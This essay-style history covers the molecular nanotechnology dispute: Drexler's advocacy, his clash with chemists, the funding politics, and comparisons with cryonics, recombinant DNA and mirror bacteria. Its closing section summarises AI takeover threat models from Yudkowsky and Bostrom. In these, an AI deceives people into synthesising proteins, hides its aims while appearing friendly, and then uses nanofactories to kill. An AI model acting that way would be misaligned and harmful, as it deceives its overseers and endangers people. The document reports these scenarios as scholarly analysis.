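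A rather different meeting, Nanocon 1, had taken place in Seattle that February, with a local nanotechnology study group among its sponsors. *Report on Nanocon 1* (Cramer, 1989) described it for readers of *Analog Science Fiction & Fact*. Drexler's ideas were thus reaching both industrial scientists, by invitation, and science-fiction readers in the same year.

The Senate also heard from Drexler. Regis, in *It's a small, small world*, an article in the magazine Reason, describes him arriving alone at a Senate office building on 26 June 1992 with 50 copies of his testimony in a cardboard box, having paid his own fare from San Francisco. The article illustrates the appeal of molecular nanotechnology with an imaginary "meat machine" the size of a microwave oven. The owner would shovel in grass clippings or old bicycle tyres and take out fresh beef two hours later.

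Drexler objected when people took him for a promoter of nanotechnology. "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it," he wrote in his reply to Garfinkel. He thought competition would make the technology effectively inevitable, so people had to understand its dangers as well as its benefits. The chapter of his book called "Engines of Destruction" supports his claim. But the distinction was subtle for someone who chaired the conferences, and journalists mostly missed it.

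### Merkle, Freitas, Kurzweil and Phoenix

Ralph Merkle had the strongest conventional reputation of Drexler's allies. He co-invented public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic. He worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, then at Zyvex, and later held a chair in computing at Georgia Tech. Robert Freitas had degrees in physics, psychology and law. In 1980, before *Engines of Creation* appeared, he helped to edit a NASA study that included a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon.

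Eight people signed the advocates' 2001 rebuttal to *Scientific American*, and Zyvex's *Scientific American (September 2001)* lists their degrees. Five had research doctorates, none of them in chemistry. A chemist could reasonably ask whether any of them had ever run a difficult reaction. The advocates could answer that they were proposing a machine, and that designing machines is engineering.

Ray Kurzweil reached the largest audience. He was already well known for inventing a reading machine for the blind, and his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made nanobots part of a general forecast of accelerating technology. He imagined scanners the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries and map it from inside. He also supported Drexler through his website, the Kurzweil Library, which introduced the Drexler–Smalley letters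 as an answer to a longstanding challenge and repeated Drexler's fear that national policy was increasing security risks.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was the smallest of these ventures and the one most concerned with danger. Chris Phoenix, a software engineer, founded it with Mike Treder in 2002 to work on the policy questions that a nanofactory would raise, above all those about weapons. It argued largely through its blog. According to Soft Machines, when Jones wrote that "matter is not digital", Phoenix replied on the Center's blog and Peterson replied on Foresight's blog, Nanodot. Critics got quick and detailed replies this way, but no referee or editor reviewed the exchanges.

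### Space, cryonics and transhumanism

The advocates shared friends and causes with three other movements. Their oldest link was to the space settlement movement. Keith Henson, who helped found the L5 Society, has said that Drexler's early ideas about nanotechnology persuaded him that cryonics could work. He signed up for it in the 1980s.

Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Freezing damages cells so badly that revival would require repairing tissue almost molecule by molecule, and Drexler had described cell-repair machines in *Engines of Creation*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), Drexler sat on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, a non-profit cryonics organisation, and Merkle was a director. Merkle's home page lists the directorship next to his fellowship at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.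 Greg Fahy of the American Red Cross also spoke at the first Foresight conference, but his work was ordinary medical research on preserving organs for transplant.

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. Many of them met on the Extropians' mailing list, where the programmer Hal Finney and others followed the nanotechnology dispute closely. In a September post, *Wired article on Drexler*, Finney (2004) told the list about a "sad article" by Regis on Drexler's declining status. Treder later became managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had co-founded.

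These ties gave some advocates a personal stake in the machines being possible. Someone who expects to be frozen has reason to hope that cell-repair devices will work, so a careful reader might discount that person's confidence. But the same stake gives no reason to invent a catastrophe and, if anything, gives a reason not to. It also can't explain the views of Joy or of the interested scientists at the 1989 meeting. And a tie to Alcor doesn't make a calculation wrong, so critics who wanted to refute *Nanosystems* still had to read it.

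### "Nanoists" and their Moses

The first big clash with the scientific press came in 1996 with *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a six-page article in *Scientific American*. Stix, who had attended a Foresight conference the previous autumn, called the advocates "Nanoists" and their hopes a prophecy that researchers working at the nanometre scale had challenged. Most of what is known about the article's tone comes from people it annoyed, but they agree that it called the conference-goers acolytes, compared Drexler to the cartoon character Mr Peabody, and ended by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on "cargo cult science", his phrase for work that has the outward form of science but lacks its rigour.

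The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* gives the advocates' account of what followed. On 19 March, Foresight posted a full rebuttal by Merkle on its website. *Scientific American* demanded that Foresight remove the passages it had quoted from the article and said the proper way to comment was a letter to the editor. Foresight refused, saying the quotations were fair use. The editor-in-chief, John Rennie, defended the article in May, and Drexler and Merkle each replied within days.

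Feynman's son Carl, a computer scientist, objected to the use of his father's words. In a letter that the Foresight Institute posted, he wrote that his father had seen no basis in physical law for ruling out the technology, and that by Stix's standard, spaceflight would have been cargo cult science before Sputnik. The magazine printed his letter in August with three others. The one supportive letter came from James Haw, a chemist at Texas A&M. Several of those who complained had a stake in the matter. Marc Arnold and Jim Von Ehr had put money into Foresight's $250,000 Feynman prize, and Von Ehr founded Zyvex the following year.

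Neither side won as clearly as it claimed. Foresight said that a later *Scientific American* web page, which linked to laboratory work, amounted to a correction, but the editors maintained that readers would find few specific errors identified in Merkle's critique. In 1997 the magazine's website praised NASA simulations of molecular gears for showing that such parts were "certainly plausible". But experimenters distrusted that kind of simulation, so the praise did not address the objections of the researchers Stix had interviewed.

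*Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004), a study of the field's use of science fiction, treats the quarrel as an example of boundary work. Stix had likened Drexler's writing to Jules Verne and H. G. Wells and set "real nanotechnology" apart from it. López found similar storytelling in the mainstream, so excluding people from science for extravagant promises would also exclude some of the critics. A 1999 government brochure promised to shape the world "atom by atom", and in it Smalley described nanotechnology as the builder's "final frontier".

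Meanwhile, scientists had started to attend the Foresight conferences. Pescovitz counted 325 people at the 1997 conference, where Smalley gave the keynote. Steven Chu, who had won the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave the keynote in 1998. The National Science Foundation held a forum alongside that meeting, and *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* lists Sun and Ford among the sponsors. *MIT Technology Review* reported that more than half of the roughly 300 registered attendees came from companies, universities or government laboratories.

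Its profile, published in March 1999, compared Drexler to Moses and suggested that he might not enter the promised land. At lunch, Drexler attacked his critics, told the audience that "there is no controversy" about who was right, and called the absence of cryonics from health policy a national disgrace. Nobody argued with him. One researcher said afterwards that he did not believe in anyone's utopia. Smalley said Drexler's books had had a tremendous effect on the field but called him "almost a bystander" at his own conferences. Whitesides saw no more enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas than there had been at the start, and perhaps less.

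Drexler declined repeated requests for an interview, so Merkle defended the assembler. He said that computer scientists were comfortable with it because "you can do it on a computer", but that it would take time to convince chemists and physicists. This was probably the most honest description of the divide from either side, and critics complained about the same thing.

### Joy's essay and the turn to fear

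In April 2000 a much more prominent spokesman took up the risk argument. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He was then Sun's chief scientist and one of the most respected software engineers in the world. He dated his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998.

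Joy argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies can copy themselves and a small group could use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or a large factory. He concluded that people should consider relinquishing them, which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether.

The weakest part of the essay is Joy's account of how he came to take nanotechnology seriously. *Engines of Creation* had impressed him in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that the machines it described might never work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist friend told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy took this as evidence that the machines were feasible too. Both technologies were called nanotechnology, but a molecular switch cannot build anything, let alone a copy of itself.

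The call to stop development came from outside the movement, and the advocates opposed it. Freitas and Merkle list two responses from that month, Merkle's remarks at a Stanford symposium on 1 April and Freitas's paper on how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. Foresight had already drafted safety guidelines, whose main rule was that nobody should build a replicator able to survive in the wild. It wanted development to continue under such rules, and later compared a failure to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament.

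In *Nanotechnology in Fact and Fiction*, a lecture to British sixth-formers, the science writer Ball (2003) credits Joy with bringing grey goo to public notice. By March 2003, according to Ball, it was "everywhere". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt people, had been a Christmas bestseller, and Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, had admitted that grey goo was his main worry about nanotechnology. Ball himself was not worried, because he did not believe the machines would work and knew of nobody seriously trying to build them.

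Ball also says that grey goo prompted environmental groups to demand a moratorium. The best-known demand was based on concern about the safety of manufactured particles. *The Big Down*, published in January 2003 by the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified seeds, asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials because so little was known about how such particles affect the body and the environment. It also opposed molecular manufacturing, but its case about particles did not depend on its claims about replicators.

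The press combined the two worries when Prince Charles became involved. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that he had read the ETC Group's work and wanted to consult scientists, and they put grey goo in the headlines. Few people did more than he did to make grey goo famous in Britain, but he wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe self-replicating robots would devour the planet. He was concerned that regulators might miss a harmful product, as they had with thalidomide.

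Martin Rees's writing suggests that the fear was not purely a fringe concern. He was a Cambridge astrophysicist and Astronomer Royal, and became president of the Royal Society in 2005. His 2003 book *Our Final Century* discussed runaway replicators among many other dangers, and gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. In the near term, he was more worried about engineered diseases.

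Joy and Rees show that accomplished people outside Foresight's circle of cryonicists could find the danger worth discussing in public, although Joy had at least spoken at its first conference. Their standing got the argument a hearing, but they add little to the evidence that the machines are possible. Joy was an expert on software and Rees on galaxies, and both relied on the advocates' technical work for the step that a chemist would question.

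### The fight over the name and the money

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay. Governments, companies and investors around the world were soon funding nanotechnology. The Economist's *Small wonders* put their total spending at more than $8.6 billion in 2004, and repeated a scientist's joke that "nano" comes from a verb meaning to seek research funding.

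Drexler's supporters believed that his vision had attracted this money and that the recipients were now trying to get rid of him. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued this early in 2004. It quoted a congressman who spoke in the House of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", and noted that the White House website mentioned assembling parts atom by atom. It argued that nobody in Washington was voting billions for products such as stain-resistant trousers. The quotations give this view some support, but legislators make grand claims about most research they fund, and better computers and medicines would have been reason enough for many of them.

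The dispute was sharpest over one provision of the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. An earlier version of the bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. At a late stage, someone changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The president signed the act on 3 December 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letters between Drexler and Smalley.

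Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, the trade association for nanotechnology companies. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the charge as a fantasy of "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers and other denizens of their mom's basements". But according to *The New Atlantis*, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. Modzelewski then called the movement's ideas "comic relief" in abusive emails to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had defended Drexler.

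The advocates saw all this as an attempt to protect the funding from a frightening story. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* says that after Joy raised the alarm, Smalley feared for the initiative that paid for his research and declared the machines impossible in order to silence the concern. It adds that none of some two dozen talks at the initiative's 2003 conference discussed molecular nanotechnology, and that the field received no direct federal funding. Drexler gave a more careful version in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004). He accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of narrowing the word "nanotechnology" to exclude his proposal, and listed their motives as misunderstanding its basis, distrusting its promise and fearing public concern, of which only the last is about money.

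Some of the evidence fits the advocates' account. Smalley hardened his position between 1997 and 2001, a period that included Joy's essay and the launch of the initiative. He also said openly that talk of dangers threatened public support. But he could have had both a financial motive and a sincere objection, and the dates don't establish which led him to harden his position.

On the other reading, officials declined to fund an idea that almost no experimenter supported. *Support for Nanobots Shrinking* (2003) quotes Kevin Ausman, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's university, as saying that nobody was working on Drexler's robots experimentally or had "the beginning of a coherent plan" to build them. Ausman was hardly neutral, but scientists had doubted the idea long before the funding existed. MIT chemists had laughed at the drawings in 1990, and Whitesides had dismissed most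 of the ideas in 1999, when there was no initiative to protect and no essay by Joy. Fear for funding may have made scientists express their doubts more loudly, but it cannot have caused those doubts.

Scepticism can explain the missing research grants, but it does not explain the missing study well. An expert review would have cost little compared with the programme, and officials who were sure the idea was empty could have expected the reviewers to agree. The Alliance's request to McCain's staff makes more sense as an attempt to keep an embarrassing subject out of an official document. The attempt partly failed, because the National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing anyway. The lobbying came from a trade association, and it is unclear how far the agencies that awarded the grants shared its motives.

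Drexler lost the fight over the name. Finney (2004) reported Reynolds's view that the industry had treated Drexler unfairly, and that even Regis's sympathetic article understated how hard the industry had tried to shape the debate. Foresight still stayed in contact with established institutions. In 2007 it published a technology roadmap with Battelle, the research organisation that helps to run several US national laboratories. Few of the newspapers that had printed stories about grey goo covered the roadmap.

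### The attacks in Mexico

In August 2011 a bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group whose name translates roughly as "Individuals Tending toward the Wild" claimed responsibility, as it had for a bomb that injured a university employee that April. The group said it was attacking nanotechnology research and cited the danger of grey goo.

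The grey goo scenario was only one of the group's reasons for the attacks. Its members objected to all technological civilisation and borrowed heavily from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombings began eight years before *Engines of Creation* appeared. They might well have chosen the same victims without having heard of Drexler. No advocate of molecular nanotechnology had called for violence, and most wanted the research to go faster. Still, people were hurt, and the attackers cited grey goo when they explained their motives. Drexler had called the scenario obsolete seven years earlier, and no laboratory in Mexico or anywhere else was known to be building a machine that could cause it.

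## Did advocacy damage the argument? Comparisons with other fields

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) has a poor reputation among chemists, and people who have studied the dispute disagree about why. The evidence may have been too weak. The advocates may have alienated chemists by taking the idea to the public before they had done much technical work. Scientists may have been protecting their money and status, or journalists may have reported a wide range of doubts as a quarrel between two camps. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different expectations about what happened.

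If weak evidence was the main cause, chemists should have doubted the idea from the start, however it was presented, and successful experiments should gradually win them over. If the public campaign did the damage, scientists should have complained about the publicity as well as the chemistry, and similar proposals should have fared better when their proponents stayed out of the newspapers. If scientists were defending their money and status, hostility should have grown with the funding, especially among those who received it. If the media were responsible, scientists' considered views should be more varied than the published quarrel suggests.

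None of these expectations is clearly wrong. Chemists had doubts before the federal programme began, which favours weak evidence over money as an explanation, but Smalley hardened his position around the time it started. He complained about frightened schoolchildren as well as about chemistry, and Moriarty and Jones held positions somewhere between his and Drexler's. This rough chronology can't settle the question, and several scholars have examined the documents more closely.

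### How scientists took over the word

The most extensive study of the documents is *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (2011), by the Finnish management researchers Granqvist and Laurila. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists in 2006. They also analysed 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the news and comment pages of *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 press stories, which together span 1986 to 2005.

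In their account, Drexler's circle gave politicians and the public a story about what tiny machines could do, which made officials receptive to a national programme. Scientists became interested in using this story during the 1990s. Once the National Nanotechnology Initiative existed, they applied the word "nanotechnology" to research they were already doing and marginalised the futurists. Futurists appeared at the sampled congressional hearings until 2003 but at none of the later ones.

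On this evidence, the popular campaign helped nanotechnology as a field but left Drexler worse off within it. Granqvist and Laurila argue that scientists who build on a popular idea expose their field to outside interference. Nanotechnology had attracted public fear as well as enthusiasm, so its researchers had a reason to keep their distance from Drexler even if they were not competing with him for grants. But the study has the least evidence for the years that matter most, when chemists first met the idea. It has no material from *Science* or Congress from before 1991, and the people interviewed in 2006 already knew the outcome, which may have affected their accounts.

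Drexler's critics shared some of his confidence about the future. In *Small, but Determined*, Mody (2004) compared Drexler's books with the writings of mainstream researchers and found technological determinism in both, the belief that a technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Drexler called the arrival of assemblers almost inevitable, and the national initiative promised a second industrial revolution in its slogan. Even Whitesides, who rejected Drexler's designs, described cells as collections of molecular nanomachines and wrote that they had completely transformed the planet. Mody describes a "ritual expulsion" of Drexler by researchers who wanted their field to be mainstream.

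López found a more striking parallel in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. One of its editors, Mihail Roco, directed the national initiative. Its contributors predicted that intelligent machines would eradicate poverty and proposed exploring direct communication between brains. López compares the report and *Engines of Creation* to science fiction built around a "novum", a single invented change from which a writer derives a whole future world. The novum is the assembler in Drexler's book, and in the report it is the merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and the study of the mind.

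Roco remained a central figure, so a person could make bold predictions without losing his standing. He could point to a large programme of laboratory research, whereas Drexler could point mainly to calculations. That difference fits the view that weak evidence was to blame for the damage. Roco's case also fits the view that money was to blame, since a person who runs a funding programme can safely make bold predictions.

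Jones later argued that nanotechnology is better understood as a socio-political project than as a new scientific field, and he doubted that it had ever become a fully coherent discipline. If he is right, Drexler lost his place in a funding category, which is weaker evidence against his ideas than rejection by an established discipline would be. However, many chemists also rejected those ideas.

People in the field also disagreed about how far ahead to look. Selin's *Time Matters* (2006) drew on 17 interviews with people involved in nanotechnology and concluded that the fight over legitimacy depended on their different time horizons. The director of NASA's nanotechnology effort began with existing technology and allowed 10 or 15 years for it to become a product. A director of the California Nanotechnology Initiative said politicians were more willing than scientists to predict when advances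 would come. Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) went further and described speculative claims as a source of legitimacy in themselves. Drexler's machines depended on several generations of tools that did not exist, so whatever their merits, they could easily look frivolous to a chemist planning a three-year grant.

### Two camps and two standards

Kaplan and Radin's *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), the main study of the media's part, asks how the 2003 letters between Drexler and Smalley came to look like a self-contained scientific controversy. Kaplan and Radin coined the term "para-scientific media" for publications like *Chemical & Engineering News*, which printed the letters. Such publications are close to scientific journals but also address other audiences. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to define what counted as real nanotechnology.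 Kaplan and Radin argue that people in the para-scientific media also used the two men to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable views. The resulting controversy attracted audiences and influenced policy and research.

The letters fit this account well. Someone who read only the letters would not learn that a scientist could accept mechanically guided chemistry for a few materials but reject the universal assembler, as Moriarty did. In 2004, The New Atlantis took a similarly simple view from the other side. It claimed that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's nanotechnology. It offered Drexler's exchange with Smalley, his most vocal scientific critic, as the test, so a failure by Smalley would count as a failure by chemistry.

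However, the two-sided format may have helped Drexler as much as it hurt him. It gave an engineer without a chemistry laboratory equal billing with a Nobel laureate in a magazine that chemists read. A 2003 feature also cannot explain doubts that chemists expressed in 1990.

Drexler and Smalley might also have been unable to settle their dispute in any format. Bueno argues in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* that their positions were incommensurable, meaning that there was no shared standard for judging between them. He finds this problem at three levels. Drexler relied on mechanical theories and Smalley on chemical ones. They had different concepts of an assembler. They also used different methods. Drexler tried to show that a machine would break no known physical law, while Smalley wanted operations that a laboratory could carry out and detect.

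Bueno does find some common ground, since both men accepted that nobody could build an assembler without suitable microscopes. He thinks this makes Smalley's overall approach more adequate, though it does not prove Smalley's objections correct. His reasoning has a gap, because people can agree that building a machine requires instruments and still disagree about whether showing that the machine is possible requires them, which was the point in dispute.

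The two sides were also closer than Bueno suggests. Drexler used transition-state theory, a chemist's tool. He had also estimated how many errors a machine could tolerate, although Bueno says he demanded perfect control over molecules. Moriarty, who shared some of Smalley's doubts, could name an experiment that would bear on the question. Still, Bueno identifies a cause of the disagreement unrelated to manners or money. Programmers and chemists could read the same pages of *Nanosystems* and disagree because they had learned different rules for deciding when a design is believable.

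### The comparison with cryonics

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) makes the fullest case that the advocates harmed themselves. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how young fields grow and what donors can do to help. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and his other cases, including MNT, more quickly. For MNT he also drew on conversations with some of its earliest advocates.

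Muehlhauser discusses MNT together with cryonics because both grew unusually slowly and seemed to make the same mistakes. People have practised cryonics since the 1960s, but by the count he cites, companies had preserved only about 250 bodies. In both fields, he writes, advocates sought a broad popular audience before they had done much scientific work. Their press coverage irritated the nearest specialists, who were chemists for MNT and cryobiologists (scientists who study life at low temperatures) for cryonics. Many felt that an idea with no compelling scientific support was getting more attention than their own work, and some wrongly believed that it was also getting a lot of money.

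The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of chemistry and cryobiology, the fields where they could most naturally have recruited researchers and raised funds. Specialists in those fields then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser takes his examples from a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who he cautions may be biased. According to Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. He says professional societies passed over members with ties to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to block new ones. He also says cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and urged a California funeral board to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down.

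His account fits MNT less closely. He lists no comparable actions by chemists against Drexler's supporters, and mentions mainly that the national initiative left Drexler out. The order of events fits only in part, because Drexler's first journal paper came before his popular book, though public discussion was well under way by the time *Nanosystems* supplied the detailed calculations. According to the introduction to Garfinkel's critique, printed in the *Whole Earth Review* in 1990, the debate so far had assumed that nanotechnology was inevitable, and critiques of the science had been absent from public discussion.

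The evidence that Drexler disparaged scientists is mixed. In a passage from *Engines of Creation* quoted by Mody, Drexler wrote that scientists' training encourages them to focus on ideas they can test with available equipment, and that this focus leaves a crucial gap. A chemist might have found this patronising, but Drexler also wrote that the habit often serves science well. He was blunter in person. For example, he told the 1998 Foresight conference that there was no controversy about who was right.

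Some of Muehlhauser's other cases suggest that a new field can survive outsider status and rudeness. Many early bioethicists were theologians or philosophers, yet they took over much of American doctors' authority over medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates that donors and other early funders achieved this with only $10–20 million. In law, scholars who applied economics to legal questions could be dismissive. One recalled colleagues who would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining why everything anyone said about it was completely wrong. By the 1980s, their approach was becoming part of mainstream academic law.

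Outsiders had room to enter bioethics because doctors had neglected medical ethics, but Drexler lacked that advantage because he was entering a field that chemists had not neglected. If the MNT advocates had a similar opening, it was in studying how factories that could quickly make new weapons would affect deterrence and arms control. Chemists had no special expertise in that subject, but few security scholars would study such factories while chemists doubted that anyone could build them.

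Muehlhauser says that cryonics and MNT may have grown so slowly entirely because it is doubtful that frozen people can be revived or assemblers built. He presents his account as a set of rough impressions, and is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference. His caution is justified, since both groups asked specialists to believe in a future technology that nobody could test. The two cases are also less than two independent pieces of evidence that advocates can ruin an idea, because the movements shared people and many cryonicists were counting on something like Drexler's cell-repair machines.

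### When specialists raised the alarm

In two other fields, the warnings came from specialists, and their colleagues took them seriously. The earlier case concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, put off one of his own experiments after colleagues worried that it might put genes from a tumour virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose laboratories had recently shown how well the method worked.

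Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, joined by lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded in 1976. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided the alarm was a mistake. The institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years, when the feared harms had not appeared.

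When Berg and his colleagues wrote their letter, they had shown that recombinant DNA methods worked, but they had no evidence that the methods had harmed anyone. Molecular biologists were willing to act on a speculative harm because they already accepted the capability behind it, whereas Drexler's readers had to accept both the capability and the harm on the basis of theory.

Mirror bacteria are a closer match for MNT, because nobody has made one and the fear is again that something self-replicating could spread through the living world. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize such a bacterium, which could then cause lethal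 infections in people, animals and plants. They also released a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

Immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates were among those who wrote the warning about mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, another co-author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Scientists discussed the risk at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium, though its recommendations are not binding. Most of the disagreement since the warning has been about how much related research to restrict. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, has defended work on mirror molecules,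 which might be useful as long-lasting medicines.

| Case | Who made the case | Technical work beforehand | How specialists replied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNT | An engineer and allies, mostly outside chemistry | One journal paper before the popular book | Mostly dismissal, with some detailed criticism | National panels set the danger aside |
| Cryonics (a promise, not a warning) | Enthusiasts outside cryobiology | Little | Dismissal and exclusion | A few small organizations |
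| Recombinant DNA | Biologists who used the method | Working experiments | Broad compliance, some dissent | A pause, a conference and official rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Biologists, one of whom had been working towards a mirror cell | A long report, released with the warning | Considerable support, with disputes over related research | Meetings and a call for a moratorium |

The mirror-bacteria case shows that specialists will take a hypothetical replicator seriously on theoretical grounds, years before anyone could build it. So the long time horizon and the lack of experiments can't fully explain why chemists dismissed MNT. But the theory behind mirror bacteria is much stronger. Ordinary bacteria already exist, whereas Drexler's stiff, dry machines have no counterpart in nature. A mirror-image molecule is also as stable as the original and reacts in the same way with other mirror-image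 molecules, so biologists don't have to assume a new kind of chemistry to believe that a mirror bacterium could live.

Berg and Adamala both gave up experiments of their own, which also weakens the idea that scientists will always suppress a frightening story to protect their work. But they had more control over what happened next than chemists would have had over a public scare about grey goo. Critics of Asilomar have long complained that the biologists there kept regulation largely in their own hands.

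### Why the comparison cannot isolate the advocates' effect

The two cases with specialist advocates also had better evidence, which attracts specialists, so they don't show that MNT would have fared better if chemists had been its advocates. Biologists were using recombinant DNA because it worked. Those who signed the warning about mirror bacteria could check the parts of the argument that fell within their own fields. If the assembler had looked convincing to chemists in 1986, some of them would probably have become its advocates.

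A simple formula shows the problem. Let *a* be the improvement in a proposal's reception when specialists advocate it, and *b* the improvement from each additional unit of evidence, *E*. The difference in reception between proposals with specialist advocates and proposals with outsider advocates is then:

difference = a + b(E_specialist − E_outsider)

The four cases show only the total difference, so they fit equally well whether *b* is close to zero (the advocates matter most) or *a* is zero (only evidence matters). More cases would not help if good evidence and specialist advocates always occurred together.

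A field's bad reputation can also drive away insiders, whose absence then seems to explain the reputation. If cryobiologists pushed sympathetic colleagues out of their societies, then cryonics lacked insiders partly because of its bad reputation. Phoenix's claim about damaged careers in atomically precise manufacturing fits the same pattern.

The advocates in these fields also asked for different things. Berg and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked a fairly small group of colleagues not to do certain experiments, and those colleagues could agree at once. The MNT advocates wanted development to continue under safety guidelines and wanted governments to prepare for a factory that nobody was building, so even a chemist who fully believed them would have had no work to stop.

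Cases that separate the quality of the evidence from the standing of the advocates would be more informative. In 1989 two established electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple apparatus. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and within months most scientists had rejected it. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. Most geologists resisted the idea until the 1960s, when studies of the sea floor supplied much stronger evidence. These examples suggest that scientists usually come to accept the better-supported view, but that an outsider may have to wait longer. Neither is a clean test, because Fleischmann and Pons were not nuclear physicists and went to the press early, and Wegener had no convincing account of what moved the continents.

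An experiment could do better by keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could show one technical proposal to chemists unfamiliar with the dispute, telling a randomly chosen half that a chemist wrote it and the other half that a futurist known for popular books did. Any difference in how the two groups judged the chemistry would measure the effect of the author's reputation. The experiment would not measure the full effect of decades of publicity, because the chemists would be judging a single document by an author they had only just heard of.

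Laboratory work may provide the opposite test, in which the evidence changes and the advocates stay the same. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the recent Ottawa papers on placing carbon atoms. If a laboratory with no connection to the company reproduced those results, and surface chemists then began to use and extend the method, weak evidence would look like the main reason for their earlier neglect. If they accepted the replication but still avoided the method even though it was useful for their own research, the advocates' reputation would be a more likely cause. Continued doubt about nanofactories would not distinguish the two explanations, because a few reliable reactions would still be a long way from a factory.

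## Nanotechnology in arguments about AI catastrophe

Most chemists ignored molecular nanotechnology, but people who worry about artificial intelligence took it up. They fear that an AI system might invent molecular machines and then use them against people. This version of the risk argument depends much less on what human engineers can do. When Jones and Moriarty objected that nobody knew how to get from present tools to a first factory, nanotechnology's advocates had to supply a route. A writer on AI can instead answer that a mind much cleverer than any chemist would find one.

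### From a book chapter to "diamondoid bacteria"

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to bring nanotechnology into the AI debate. He is an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. titotal quotes his 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, earlier than Drexler's own rough figure of 2015.

In his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection, Yudkowsky (2008) wanted to show how a program could quickly gain power over the physical world without an army of robots. His imagined AI designs proteins and gets people who do not know their purpose to make and mix them. This produces crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery until it reaches molecular nanotechnology. He thought this might take about a week. A week would feel like 19,000 years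 to a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, and he allowed that he might think of a better plan himself if he had that long.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the scenario to a much larger readership, in a box that credits Yudkowsky. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarizes the four phases of Bostrom's own takeover story: researchers build an AI that can improve itself, it becomes far more capable, it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then it acts openly. For the last phase, Bostrom imagined nanofactories all over the world releasing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots, though he added that a superintelligence could probably devise something more effective. These machines are not part of his central argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out that argument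 as premises, and the relevant one is only that the AI would have the cognitive and physical means to control any resources on Earth.

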